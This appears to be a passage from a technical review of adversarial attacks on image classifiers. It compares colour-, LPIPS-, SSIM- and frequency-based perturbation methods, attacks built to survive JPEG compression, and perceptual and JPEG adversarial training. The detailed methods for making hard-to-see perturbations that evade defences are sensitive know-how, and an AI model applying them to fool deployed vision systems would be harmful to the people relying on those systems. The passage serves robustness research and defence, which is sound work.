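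These colour distances may be wrong. Rony and colleagues checked PerC-AL's original code against test colours published by Sharma and colleagues, and found errors in its CIEDE2000 formula that made both the values and the gradients wrong. If Zhao and colleagues used that code, the errors affect every colour distance in their tables, including the 318 and 114 quoted earlier to illustrate pooling, and PerC-AL was minimising a distorted version of the metric. The RGB figures don't depend on the formula, so the larger perturbations are real, but the size of the saving in true CIEDE2000 distance is unknown.

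### Confident mistakes and transfer

Zhao and colleagues expected colour distance to matter more when the attacker wants a confident mistake. They don't claim a dramatic benefit for the smallest perturbations, which are hard to see anyway. For untargeted attacks that only just succeed, the average colour distance was 54 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 27 for PerC-AL. With a confidence margin of 40, the distances were 242 and 115. The ratio hardly changed, but the absolute gap grew more than fourfold.

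They then tested the confident images, computed on Inception v3, on three other networks. They counted only the 767 photographs that all four networks had originally labeled correctly.

| Attack, margin of 40 | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 6.3% | 10.6% | 4.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 3.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| DDN | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| PerC-C&W | 4.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
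| PerC-AL | 4.3% | 7.2% | 2.4% |

All the transfer rates are very low. PerC-AL beats Carlini and Wagner's attack by about 16 photographs on VGG-16 and about five on ResNet-152. BIM transferred best, but its colour distance was 576, five times PerC-AL's. PerC-AL's small gain may simply come from its larger RGB perturbation, the advantage Zhao and colleagues hoped for. The gain would be of little use to an attacker who needed reliable transfer.

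They judged the images by eye and thought the colour-based ones looked better, but ran no observer study. Since the attacks minimise CIEDE2000 directly, a low CIEDE2000 score isn't enough to show that these images look better.

### The same colour limit at every pixel

Bassett and colleagues wanted an attack nearly as cheap as FGSM. They convert the image to CIELAB, where the distance between two colours is Euclidean, and limit the change at each pixel to $\alpha$. One step then has an exact solution:

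$$\delta_i=\alpha\,\frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert_2},$$

where $g_i$ holds the three components of the loss gradient at pixel $i$, calculated in CIELAB. Every pixel moves the same perceptual distance, in whichever colour direction affects the classifier most. The extra cost is small: ten iterations took 1.81 seconds on a processor, against 1.71 for FGSM.

This limit redistributes the allowed change between colour channels but not between regions of the image. In a photograph of a dog on grass, the changes to the grass were mostly in red, which was scarce there, and less so in blue. The changes to the white dog were spread more evenly across the channels. But because a single $\alpha$ applies to the whole picture, a clear sky gets as much change as the grass.

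Their second version therefore multiplies $\alpha$ by a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 from a Sobel filter, which responds to edges. A perfectly smooth area has a weight of 0, so it can't change. On a photograph of a submarine, the sum of all absolute changes was 37% lower than with FGSM, while the L2 length was almost the same (3.77 against 3.82). The attack made larger changes in fewer places, mostly the water, and left the sky nearly untouched.

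Restricting the regions lowered the success rate. Out of 100 photographs, the edge-weighted attack fooled Inception v3 on 91, while FGSM and the plain colour-aware attack fooled it on all 100. The rates were the same when the attacks had to produce the label "coffee mug". Only three photographs resisted the edge-weighted attack in both tests, so whether the permitted regions were enough depended on the label as well as the picture. Bassett and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each method to fool as many of the first ten images as possible, so the success rates don't compare the methods at equal distortion.

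The evaluation used the rating network NIMA instead of human observers. The edge-weighted attack changed NIMA's ratings least, but that is only weak evidence that people wouldn't notice the changes to the images.

### Staying within an LPIPS limit

Bassett and colleagues' limit would be easy to enforce over many steps, because an attack can shorten any colour change that is too long. An LPIPS limit is harder to enforce. The set of images within it is not convex, so a blend of two allowed images may fall outside the set, and finding the nearest allowed image is itself an optimisation problem.

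Laidlaw and colleagues approached the problem in two ways. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) follows PGD's pattern of a step and a projection. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of scaled features that a network such as AlexNet computes for an image, and let $A$ be the matrix that records how each feature responds to each colour value. A small perturbation then changes the features by about $A\delta$. The best step with an LPIPS length of $\eta$ is

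$$\delta=\eta\,\frac{(A^{\top}A)^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}(A^{\top}A)^{-1}g}} .$$

This is the rule $M^{-1}g$ again, with $M=A^{\top}A$. For a 299 × 299 colour photograph, $M$ would have about 72 billion entries. PPGD avoids constructing it by using the conjugate gradient method, which only needs to multiply the matrix by one vector at a time. If the step goes beyond the limit, a variant of Newton's method brings the image approximately back to it.

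The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) replaces the limit with a penalty. It maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x')-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert_2-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. LPA varies $\lambda$ to find an image that both fools the classifier and stays within $\varepsilon$.

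The choice of search method made a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues ran both attacks with an LPIPS limit of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist LPIPS-based attacks. Its accuracy was 26.6% under PPGD and 9.8% under LPA, although both attacks had the same set of images to choose from. (Their LPIPS omits the learned weights and takes a square root, so 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 in the squared form given earlier.)

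A network trained on L-infinity noise kept 49% accuracy against such noise at 8/255 but 0% against LPA. This doesn't show that LPA is more efficient, because the two limits may permit different amounts of visible change. The observer study is more informative. It found that PPGD and LPA succeeded more often than the other five attacks at the same level of visibility to people. This is the best evidence that minimising or limiting a perceptual distance makes attacks stronger without making them more visible to people, although the attacks faced different defended networks.

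LPIPS doesn't give luma or chroma a fixed weight. A change adds little to the distance if it barely affects the metric's features, and that depends on the surrounding pixels. The attacks can therefore combine small shifts, recolouring and noise. LPA also succeeded on nearly all the photographs that L2 or pixel-moving attacks could alter successfully. In the earlier comparisons of channels, LPIPS penalised chroma less than CIEDE2000 did, so an LPIPS-limited attack should keep more of its colour changes. However, Laidlaw and colleagues didn't measure how the changes divided between luma and chroma.

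The choice of feature network matters too. If the features come from the classifier under attack, the metric penalises changes to the same features that the attack needs to change. If they come from AlexNet, the attacker can look for changes that mislead the classifier without affecting AlexNet's features. AlexNet and the other networks used for LPIPS are also insensitive to some image changes. *E-LPIPS* (2019) found that an attack under a fixed LPIPS limit could move images about five times as far in L2 as an attack limited by a more robust version of the metric.

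### SSIM as a constraint

Hameed and György look for a misclassified image whose SSIM stays above a threshold. The product of SSIM's two factors is awkward to optimise, so they set a separate minimum for each, $\zeta_1$ for brightness and $\zeta_2$ for contrast and structure:

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu')^2}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1}\le 1-\zeta_1,\qquad \frac{\lVert(x-\mu)-(x'-\mu')\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x-\mu\rVert_2^2+\lVert x'-\mu'\rVert_2^2+C_2}\le 1-\zeta_2 .$$

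Each condition alone defines a convex set of images unless the original and altered images are strongly opposed in brightness or pattern, which extra conditions rule out. The attack gives each condition a weight that rises while the image violates the condition and falls towards zero otherwise. It adjusts these weights and the perturbation at the same time. The classifier is not convex either, so the attack is not guaranteed to find the best image.

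On CIFAR-10, Hameed and György set both thresholds to 0.99. Meeting both would keep SSIM above 0.98, but the attack didn't always do so. Against the strongest of three defended networks, 0.65% of its successful images had an SSIM below 0.7, compared with 4.5% for the elastic-net attack, which penalises L1 and L2 length. When the researchers accepted only images with an SSIM of at least 0.9, their attack's success rate was about 20 percentage points higher than the elastic-net attack's.

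They also improved PGD without changing its updates, by keeping the successful image with the highest SSIM from all 20 steps instead of the last image. At a minimum SSIM of 0.8, this raised success by about 6% to 11%.

How an SSIM limit affects where an attack puts its noise depends on how SSIM is computed. With the usual small windows, noise lowers SSIM less in textured areas, so the attack should move noise there. But Hameed and György's equations use the mean and variance of the whole image. Taken literally, they penalise noise in a sky as much as the same noise in a hedge, so SSIM loses most of its ability to steer the attack.

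Colour is a bigger problem. Averaging SSIM over red, green and blue does not steer an attack towards the less visible blue noise on the green patch, and greyscale SSIM would not limit colour changes that leave the grey values the same. Even with the RGB average, Hameed and György could see changes in images that scored 0.95 or more.

### One optimiser for several distances

The attacks described so far differ in their search methods as well as their metrics, so a poor result may be the optimiser's fault. Rony and colleagues designed ALMA, the Augmented Lagrangian Method for Adversarial attacks, to minimise any distance with a gradient. It measures how far the image is from a mistake by

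$$q=\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\neq y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the network's highest and third-highest class scores. The value is positive while the network still gives the correct label and negative once it makes a mistake. Dividing by the gap between scores means that multiplying all of them by a constant has no effect.

ALMA minimises the distance plus a penalty on $q$. The penalty has a weight $\mu$, and a second parameter $\rho$ controls how sharply it reacts. At every step the attack calculates a new weight,

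$$\hat\mu=\begin{cases}\mu+2\mu\rho q+\tfrac12\rho^2q^2 & \text{if } q\ge0,\\[1ex] \mu/(1-\rho q)^2 & \text{if } q<0,\end{cases}$$

which is larger than $\mu$ before the mistake and smaller after it. This replaces the repeated runs that Carlini and Wagner's method needs to find a good weight. On its own, the rule makes $\mu$ jump about, so in runs of 1,000 steps ALMA moves only a tenth of the way from $\mu$ to $\hat\mu$ each time. In one example with a handwritten digit, this smoothing shortened the final L2 perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

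The metrics also need different step sizes, because a distance of 0.1 is small for L2 but large for LPIPS. ALMA sets its first step to increase the distance by 0.1 for L2, 0.05 for CIEDE2000 and 0.001 for LPIPS. It keeps that step size until the model misclassifies the image, then gradually reduces it to a hundredth of its initial value.

Rony and colleagues tested it on three ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, one ordinary and two with adversarial training. The table gives the geometric mean of the three networks' median distances. ALMA used 1,000 steps and fooled all three networks on every image.

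| Distance | ALMA | Penalty attack | Specialised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 12.10 | 12.83 (elastic net) | 7.58 (FMN) |
| L2 | 0.35 | 0.57 (Carlini and Wagner) | 0.34 (APGD) |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.63 | 1.39 | 3.42 (PerC-AL) |
| LPIPS | 0.0113 | 0.0207 | 0.0579 (LPA) |

FMN extends DDN to other norms. Its L1 distance is much lower than ALMA's, but it failed on about 6% of images. APGD is a refined version of PGD. The team ran it repeatedly to find the smallest budget at which it succeeded, which took about six times as much computation as ALMA.

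ALMA's largest gains were on the two perceptual distances. PerC-AL and LPA had produced images several times further from the originals than necessary. PerC-AL's faulty formula explains some of its gap, but LPA's distance was also five times ALMA's, even after a binary search for its smallest workable limit. Earlier results for perceptual attacks may therefore overstate the distance an attack needs under each metric. On CIFAR-10, however, the simple penalty attack beat ALMA on LPIPS (0.0047 against 0.0060), using about seven times as many steps.

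The CIEDE2000 values in the table must be on a different scale from Zhao and colleagues' pooled distances. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the shortest L2 perturbations had a median length of about 0.09. Pure luma noise of that length on mid-grey would have a pooled CIEDE2000 distance of about 5, yet ALMA's median is 0.13. The values can rank these attacks against each other, but comparing them with the usual visibility threshold of 1 can't show whether anyone would see the changes.

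The choice of distance also affected which defended network looked stronger. Under L2, ALMA needed a median distance of 0.84 to fool the network trained on L2 attacks and 0.54 to fool the one trained on L-infinity attacks. LPIPS gave the same order, but CIEDE2000 reversed it, with 1.34 for the L2-trained network and 1.46 for the L-infinity-trained one.

### DASH mixes existing attacks

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, use a perceptual metric to combine older attacks instead of guiding each pixel. DASH runs ten standard attacks, including PGD and Carlini and Wagner's, and takes a weighted average of their images. A second stage attacks that average in the same way, and a third attacks the result. DASH learns the weights by minimising

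$$1.3\,p_y(x')+\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')\big),$$

where $p_y$ is the network's confidence in the correct label. SSIM acts here as a penalty, not a hard limit. Nafi and colleagues point out that there is no way to clip an image to an exact SSIM budget, as one can with L-infinity.

DASH assigns weights to ten attacks and a do-nothing option at each of three stages. It learns these 33 weights once for a network and then applies them to every image. Having so few weights makes the search easy, but it limits how much SSIM can influence the distribution of changes within an image. Using SSIM can shift weight towards attacks that tend to do less damage, but it can't move the change from a sky to a hedge in a particular photograph, or from chroma to luma, unless one of the ten attacks does so.

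DASH was very successful against networks with adversarial training, but it didn't always preserve SSIM better than older methods. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, DASH and Carlini and Wagner's attack both succeeded on 99.8% of images. The older attack had a higher SSIM (0.954 against 0.932), but DASH had a lower LPIPS (0.016 against 0.021). DASH had a clear advantage when the defender compressed or cleaned the images before classifying them.

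On a CIFAR-100 network, going from one stage to two raised success from 73% to 100% but lowered SSIM from 0.985 to 0.946. Nafi and colleagues credit the extra stages with helping the search escape poor solutions. Another possible reason is that extra stages enlarge the budget. Each stage can add up to 7 levels of noise to the previous stage's image, so two stages could change a value by 14 levels. Testing a single stage with a larger limit would help distinguish the two explanations.

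They also replaced SSIM with LPIPS in the objective. Oddly, the resulting images had a slightly worse average LPIPS, 0.0155, than those from the SSIM version, 0.0139. The scale of the penalty could be responsible. In the SSIM version, $1-\mathrm{SSIM}$ averaged about 0.056, four times the LPIPS distance of the same images. If the weights in the objective stayed the same, switching to LPIPS made the penalty much weaker, so DASH was less constrained to keep the distortion low.

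## Do frequency, texture and defences change the best allocation?

Frequency and defences can change the best allocation as much as the choice between luma and chroma does. High-frequency luma noise was the most efficient against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, but medium frequencies worked better on ImageNet photographs and on networks that receive JPEG-compressed images. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the best frequencies were medium or low, depending on the metric. Texture also matters because noise is harder to see in busy areas than in a smooth sky, but there is less evidence about how much an attacker gains from this.

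### Frequency weights on DCT coefficients

Sielmann's limit on each JPEG coefficient includes a weight $\lambda$ for the coefficient's frequency, which the earlier examples set to 1. Changing the weights favours coarse or fine patterns without changing the channel's budget $\varepsilon$. He compared four sets of weights:

- Equal weights give every frequency the same relative limit.
- High-frequency weights follow JPEG's quantisation table $Q$, which lists the step size for rounding each coefficient. The steps are larger for fine patterns, so $\lambda=Q/\max Q$ is about 0.13 for a block's average brightness and 0.82 for its finest pattern.
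- Low-frequency weights reverse this order. (The printed formula would make most of them negative, so it probably contains a misprint.)
- Medium-frequency weights copy the spread of changes from the most successful attack in Sielmann's earlier tests with absolute budgets. They therefore have a small head start, because they come from an attack that already worked well.

The names describe changes relative to each coefficient's size, which can mislead. Suppose a block's average-brightness coefficient is 400 and its finest-pattern coefficient is 2. With a budget of 0.25 and high-frequency weights, the limits are

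$$0.25\times0.13\times400=13\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25\times0.82\times2=0.41 .$$

Rounding erases the second change, so at this budget a "high-frequency" attack would mostly alter the coarse pattern. Fine coefficients change only at larger budgets. When Sielmann adjusted his luma attacks to have the same average LPIPS on CIFAR-10, the high-frequency attack had a budget of 2.7 and the low-frequency attack 0.6. At a budget of 2.7, the high-frequency weights let the finest coefficient change by up to 2.2 times its own size.

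### Which frequencies were most efficient?

Sielmann computed luma-only perturbations on an undefended ResNet and tried them on three DenseNets. One had no defence, one compressed every incoming image to JPEG quality 50, and one was adversarially trained on RGB noise of up to 8 levels. The table shows which weights gave the most success at a given distance.

| Target network | CIFAR-10, LPIPS | CIFAR-10, CIEDE2000 | ImageNet, LPIPS | ImageNet, CIEDE2000 |
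|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | high | high | medium | medium |
| JPEG-compressed inputs | medium | medium | medium | medium |
| Adversarially trained | low | medium | nearly equal | low, by a little |

Medium frequencies are the safest choice for an attacker who doesn't know the defence. Even on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, they were only slightly less efficient than high frequencies. The high-frequency attack's performance depended much more on the target network. Under LPIPS, it ranked first on the undefended CIFAR-10 network but last on both defended ones.

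The two datasets may differ partly because of image size. A CIFAR-10 image is only four JPEG blocks wide, while a 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photograph is 28 blocks wide. The finest horizontal pattern in a block has 3.5 cycles, or 14 cycles across the CIFAR-10 image, and the coarsest varying pattern has half a cycle, which is also 14 cycles across the photograph. So "high" frequency on CIFAR-10 and "low" frequency on ImageNet can describe details of the same size relative to the object.

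Other work finds the same difference between datasets. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) measured how strongly each DCT frequency affects a network's output. According to Sielmann's summary, undefended CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies and ImageNet networks to lower ones. The pattern may extend to transformers. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), perturbations computed on an ordinary ImageNet ViT-B/16 depended less on high frequencies than those computed on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The ViT also relied more on medium frequencies than the other two ImageNet models compared did.

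### Where the metrics disagreed

LPIPS and CIEDE2000 ranked low-frequency noise differently on both defended CIFAR-10 networks. With compressed inputs, the high-frequency attack was the least efficient under LPIPS but more efficient than the low-frequency attack under CIEDE2000. On the adversarially trained network, the low-frequency attack was the most efficient under LPIPS, while the medium-frequency attack was the most efficient under CIEDE2000.

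This may be because pooled CIEDE2000 doesn't account for how changes are arranged, while LPIPS can penalise fine grain more than a smooth shadow. That would explain the CIFAR-10 results but not those on the adversarially trained ImageNet network, where CIEDE2000 was the metric that slightly favoured coarse noise. Sielmann suspects image size is responsible. He enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels across before computing LPIPS, so a one-pixel speck became a blotch about seven pixels wide.

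A white-box test on CIFAR-10 gave mostly the same ranking as the transfer tests. The exception was the adversarially trained network, where medium frequencies beat low ones even under LPIPS.

Sielmann also trained a small network to choose the weights, with a separate set for each channel. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the most efficient set had its largest luma weights at the lowest frequencies and its largest chroma weights at higher ones. A single frequency rule for all three channels may be a poor choice, but the evidence is weak because the training alternated between raising the classifier's loss and lowering CIEDE2000 distance, and neither goal determines how much each chroma weight should matter.

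### Is adversarial noise mostly high-frequency?

Many defences assume that adversarial noise is mostly in the high frequencies. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that common attacks concentrate their noise there, and *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* finds that the damage to an image's spectrum tends to grow with frequency. Both papers study purification, a defence that adds random noise to an incoming image and then uses a diffusion model to restore a clean one. If the damage is mostly in the fine detail, the defender can keep the coarse content and rebuild the rest.

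Some of this pattern comes from the photographs, whose coefficients shrink as frequency rises. Sielmann's analysis of RGB BIM divides each change by the size of the original coefficient, so even noise with equal strength at every frequency would appear to increase with frequency. The comparison between networks is more informative. The luma changes rose steeply with frequency on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and much less steeply on the adversarially trained one.

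Restricting attacks to one frequency band is a more direct test. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran PGD on models that take both images and text, with a bound of 8/255 and 400 samples. The attack succeeded on 79% of samples when restricted to low frequencies and 82% when restricted to high ones. Attacks can therefore succeed in either band, although perturbations with the same bound may not be equally visible.

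Results on CLIP, another model that relates images to text, fit the usual assumption better. When *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) removed middle and high frequencies from images, the features of adversarial images changed abruptly, while those of clean images stayed fairly stable.

A defence that targets only fine noise could miss some attacks. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters an image's compact code inside a generative model instead of its pixels, and the resulting perturbation is mostly low-frequency. Purification may also work against these low-frequency changes. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) found it effective against distortions from low to high frequencies.

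### Why compression removes fine noise and colour noise

JPEG compression weakens an attack in two steps. Chroma subsampling averages the colour noise of neighbouring pixels, and quantisation then rounds each coefficient $F$ to a multiple of its step $Q$:

$$F'=Q\cdot\mathrm{round}(F/Q).$$

If the original coefficient is zero, as many fine-detail ones are, a change survives only if it is larger than half a quantization step.

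Suppose an attack adds independent noise of +8 or −8 levels to every pixel of a channel. Each luma coefficient then changes by about 8 units, with a roughly normal spread. Subsampling halves the chroma noise, so chroma coefficients change by about 4. The table shows how many changes survive, estimated from these figures and Sielmann's step sizes for JPEG quality 75.

| Pattern in the block | Luma step | Luma changes that survive | Chroma step | Chroma changes that survive |
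|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsest horizontal | 6 | 71% | 9 | 26% |
| Middle horizontal | 12 | 45% | 50 | almost none |
| Finest, in both directions | 50 | 0.2% | 50 | almost none |

Sielmann's defended network uses quality 50, where the steps are about twice as large. Compression therefore favours perturbations in luma over chroma, and coarse or medium patterns over fine ones.

Sielmann's measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Compressing the inputs made RGB noise and luma noise added to individual pixels much less efficient. Attacks on all three channels lost more efficiency than luma-only attacks, and medium- and low-frequency luma attacks on JPEG coefficients lost very little. The luma pixel and luma coefficient attacks change the same channel, so their results differ because of how they spread the change within it.

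Two ImageNet examples suggest the size of the effect. To fool the network with compressed inputs, Sielmann needed an LPIPS distance of 0.13 on one photograph with medium-frequency luma noise, 0.52 with luma pixel noise and 0.63 with RGB noise. On the other photograph, the corresponding distances were 1.14, 1.90 and 1.85.

The colour-minimising attack PerC-AL shows the same weakness. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 network, with distortion measured by CIEDE2000, its RGB version was more efficient than Sielmann's versions that change only the luma JPEG coefficients. When the target compressed its inputs, the RGB version became much less efficient than the medium- and low-frequency versions.

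### Attacks that allow for compression

An attacker who expects compression can include it in the optimisation. The obstacle is rounding, which has a gradient of zero almost everywhere and so gives the attack no direction to follow. An attack by Shin and Song, which Sielmann used for comparison, replaces rounding with

$$\mathrm{round}(x)+\big(x-\mathrm{round}(x)\big)^3 .$$

This approximation turns 3.4 into 3.064, which is close to the rounded value of 3 but still changes with $x$. Sielmann found that the basic version of the attack worked only when the defender used the same JPEG quality as the attacker. Shin and Song's stronger version combines gradients for several JPEG qualities.

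This stronger version of Shin and Song's attack and Sielmann's medium-frequency luma attack performed about equally well overall against inputs compressed at quality 50. When the images from both attacks were saved at reduced quality, Sielmann's was more efficient for large perturbations and Shin and Song's for small ones, which matter more to an attacker who wants to avoid notice. But Sielmann's attack did clearly better against undefended targets, and it took 72 seconds on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 218 for Shin and Song's.

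A simpler way to make the attack more efficient is to leave coefficients that are already zero unchanged. A coefficient that rounds to zero at quality 100 also rounds to zero at any lower quality, so small changes to it tend to disappear. When Sielmann saved the attacked images at quality 75 or 50, leaving zeros unchanged made all four sets of weights more efficient. High-frequency weights then outperformed low-frequency ones even against compressed inputs. The attack no longer changed the many high-frequency coefficients that were zero, where changes are either erased or conspicuous.

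In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025) combine constrained optimisation with a search over compression settings to find small perturbations that survive compression. They report better results than earlier compression-resistant PGD-type attacks for the same amount of perturbation. This supports the search method, but equal amounts of perturbation can still differ in visibility.

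Another approach gives the noise a spectrum similar to the image's. Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026) describes Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), which Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published in December 2025. IFAP computes a perturbation from the network's gradients, then shapes it in the DCT domain so that its strength across frequencies follows the image's. Earlier frequency attacks mostly applied one fixed mask to every image. Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, everyday objects, and textures such as terrain and fabric. They found that its noise matched the structure and texture of the originals better than noise from other attacks, and that it resisted JPEG compression and blurring.

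The resistance to compression makes sense because photographs have their largest coefficients at low frequencies, where JPEG's rounding steps are small. Noise that follows the photograph's spectrum is therefore strongest where it is most likely to survive. The case for lower visibility is less clear, because one of the measures, Freq_Cossim, scores how closely the noise's spectrum follows the image's, which is the property that IFAP enforces.

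Sielmann's equal weights apply a similar rule, limiting every change in proportion to the original coefficient. On his undefended networks, high- or medium-frequency weights were more efficient. Matching the image's spectrum may therefore be a good way for an attack to survive compression, but not the most efficient allocation against every network.

### Hiding noise in texture

Frequency weights control how coarse or fine the noise is, but the attacker must also decide where in the picture to put it. A faint pattern is harder to see on top of a busy one, an effect called visual masking. Small changes are also harder to see in very dark areas.

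Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, turn these effects into a budget for each pixel. They use a just-noticeable-difference model from image compression, which estimates the largest change that people will miss:

$$\mathrm{JND}=T+L-0.3\,\min(T,L).$$

Here $T$ is the masking effect of texture, which they compute with directional filters and an edge map. $L$ is the tolerance due to local brightness, and the last term allows for overlap between the two. For an average brightness $b$ above 127,

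$$L=3+\frac{3\,(b-127)}{128}.$$

(The printed formula for darker areas falls to 0 at mid-grey and then jumps to 3, so it seems to be missing a constant.) In a smooth sky with a brightness of 200 and no texture, the noise limit is 4.7 levels. Foliage of the same brightness with a texture term of 12 has a limit of $12+4.7-1.4=15.3$ levels, more than three times the sky's.

Each attack step then moves a pixel by a fraction of its own limit, in the direction of the gradient's sign. Wang, Feng and colleagues compute the limits from a greyscale image and copy them to red, green and blue, so the method shifts budget between regions but isn't designed to shift it between luma and chroma. They found that exceeding the limits occasionally did little harm, so they also allow a multiplier above 1, and the limits therefore don't guarantee an invisible result.

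Their second attack sets a limit for each DCT coefficient. The limit is the product of a term for the eye's sensitivity to that frequency and a term for masking within the block. In transfer tests at comparable perceptual quality, the attack raised success by more than 10% on average over the baseline attacks.

*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports a similar gain from a frequency-sensitivity model. A universal attack adds the same perturbation to every image, so it can't hide its noise in the texture of a particular image. The frequency-tuned attack set its limits by the eye's sensitivity to each frequency, and its fooling rate was about 10% higher than that of an ordinary universal attack. The whole images looked about equally altered, but stronger patterns were visible in close-up. The low-frequency perturbations mostly looked like patches of colour, and the attack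 worked best when it could use all frequencies.

PerC-AL needs an extra term to take texture into account, because CIEDE2000 compares each pixel only with its own original. Zhao and colleagues also tried combining colour distance with information about local structure. One way to do this is to multiply each pixel's colour difference by a weight $w_i$ that is smaller in busy areas. For small changes and a distance that adds up squares, the best change at a pixel is then proportional to

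$$\frac{g_i}{w_i^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the classifier's gradient there. Halving the weight therefore quadruples the change. A just-noticeable-difference budget responds more mildly, since doubling a pixel's limit only doubles its change.

Bassett and colleagues' edge-aware attack is stricter, because it forbids any change in perfectly smooth areas. They found that it could still cause misclassification fairly easily, even when it had to produce a chosen label. But an edge filter is an imperfect guide to masking. For example, it responds strongly to a roofline against a clear sky, although the sky beside the roofline can't hide much noise.

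The gradient in the formula matters as much as the texture weight. A region should get more of the budget if the classifier responds strongly to it or if people are unlikely to notice a change there. Sielmann tested a version of his attack that scaled each change by the size of the gradient, rather than changing every block by the same relative amount. On CIFAR-10, this version moved the noise towards the centre of the image, where the object usually is, and was slightly more efficient with high-, medium- and low-frequency weights. Two stricter rules, which blocked some changes, made the attack less efficient.

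### Adversarial training moves the weak point

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool overall, but the improvement is uneven across frequencies. RGB attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network disturb much of the fine detail, so a network trained on them learns to rely on coarser patterns. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) tested this by gradually adding high frequencies back to filtered images. Adversarially trained networks soon stopped gaining accuracy, which suggests they made little use of the finer detail.

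As a result, attacks can become more efficient by moving to coarser patterns. Sielmann's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted RGB noise and luma pixel noise well but was much weaker against medium- and low-frequency luma attacks. Adversarial training still lowered the success of small and medium-sized low-frequency perturbations, but by less than it lowered the success of fine-grained ones.

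Adversarial training shifts sensitivity towards low frequencies less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where undefended networks depend less on low and medium frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* found that a CIFAR-10 network went from being most sensitive to high frequencies to being most sensitive to low ones after adversarial training. An ImageNet network became more robust across the spectrum and remained most sensitive to low frequencies.

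### Training on perceptual attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to avoid such gaps by training on any change within an LPIPS limit. Their perceptual adversarial training (PAT) adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}J_\theta(x',y)\Big],$$

where $d$ is the LPIPS distance and the average runs over training images. The inner attack has to be fast, so they use a shortened version of their Lagrangian attack that neither searches for the best penalty weight nor forces the final image inside the limit.

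Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) was tested on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with five attacks not used in its training: L2 noise, L-infinity noise, JPEG changes, small pixel movements and recolouring. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. PAT reached 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for training on L2 noise and 0.5% for training on L-infinity noise. A network that is weak against any one of the attacks scores low on this test, so the result is good evidence that PAT protects against more kinds of change than training on either type of noise.

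PAT still leaves most images vulnerable to at least one of the five attacks. The full Lagrangian attack was even stronger, reducing even the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy. PAT also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Sielmann measured 74.5% for a PAT network on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.0% for his undefended DenseNet, although the two networks have different designs.

### Training on JPEG attacks

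Sielmann instead covered the frequency range directly. For each training batch, he chose at random between luma-only and all-channel attacks and among his four sets of weights. He used the medium-frequency weights 44% of the time, the high-frequency weights 28%, the low-frequency weights 22% and equal weights 6%. Two thirds of the attacks changed all three channels. He set the budgets to give about the same average LPIPS distance as RGB noise with a bound of 8 levels.

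On CIFAR-10, this closed much of the gap in transfer tests. Within an LPIPS distance of 1, his luma attacks on JPEG coefficients fooled the JPEG-trained network on fewer than 20% of images, compared with more than 40% for the network trained on RGB noise. The JPEG-trained network was only slightly weaker against RGB noise, despite not being trained on it. Its overall robustness was similar to PAT's, though it resisted luma attacks somewhat better and PAT resisted coefficient attacks on all three channels slightly better.

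The method again reduced accuracy on unaltered images, to 74.7%, compared with 82.1% after RGB training. On ImageNet, it slightly improved resistance to large JPEG perturbations but left the network considerably more vulnerable to RGB noise than RGB training did. Sielmann had chosen the mixture of attacks by experiment on CIFAR-10 and lacked the resources to repeat the search on ImageNet.

White-box attacks also reduced the advantage on CIFAR-10, because RGB noise could follow the gradients towards the low frequencies that the network relied on. The next table gives the average distances that attacks minimising LPIPS needed on the two defended CIFAR-10 networks. Every attack succeeded on at least 98% of images.

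| Attack | RGB-trained: LPIPS | RGB-trained: CIEDE2000 | JPEG-trained: LPIPS | JPEG-trained: CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB pixels | 0.029 | 60 | 0.038 | 69 |
| Luma, low frequencies | 0.050 | 67 | 0.13 | 133 |
| Luma, medium frequencies | 0.053 | 57 | 0.172 | 119 |
| Luma, high frequencies | 0.087 | 63 | 0.22 | 135 |

JPEG training more than tripled the LPIPS distance the medium-frequency luma attack needed, but raised the distance for the RGB attack by only about 30%. The network therefore became more robust mainly to the kinds of change it had seen in training.

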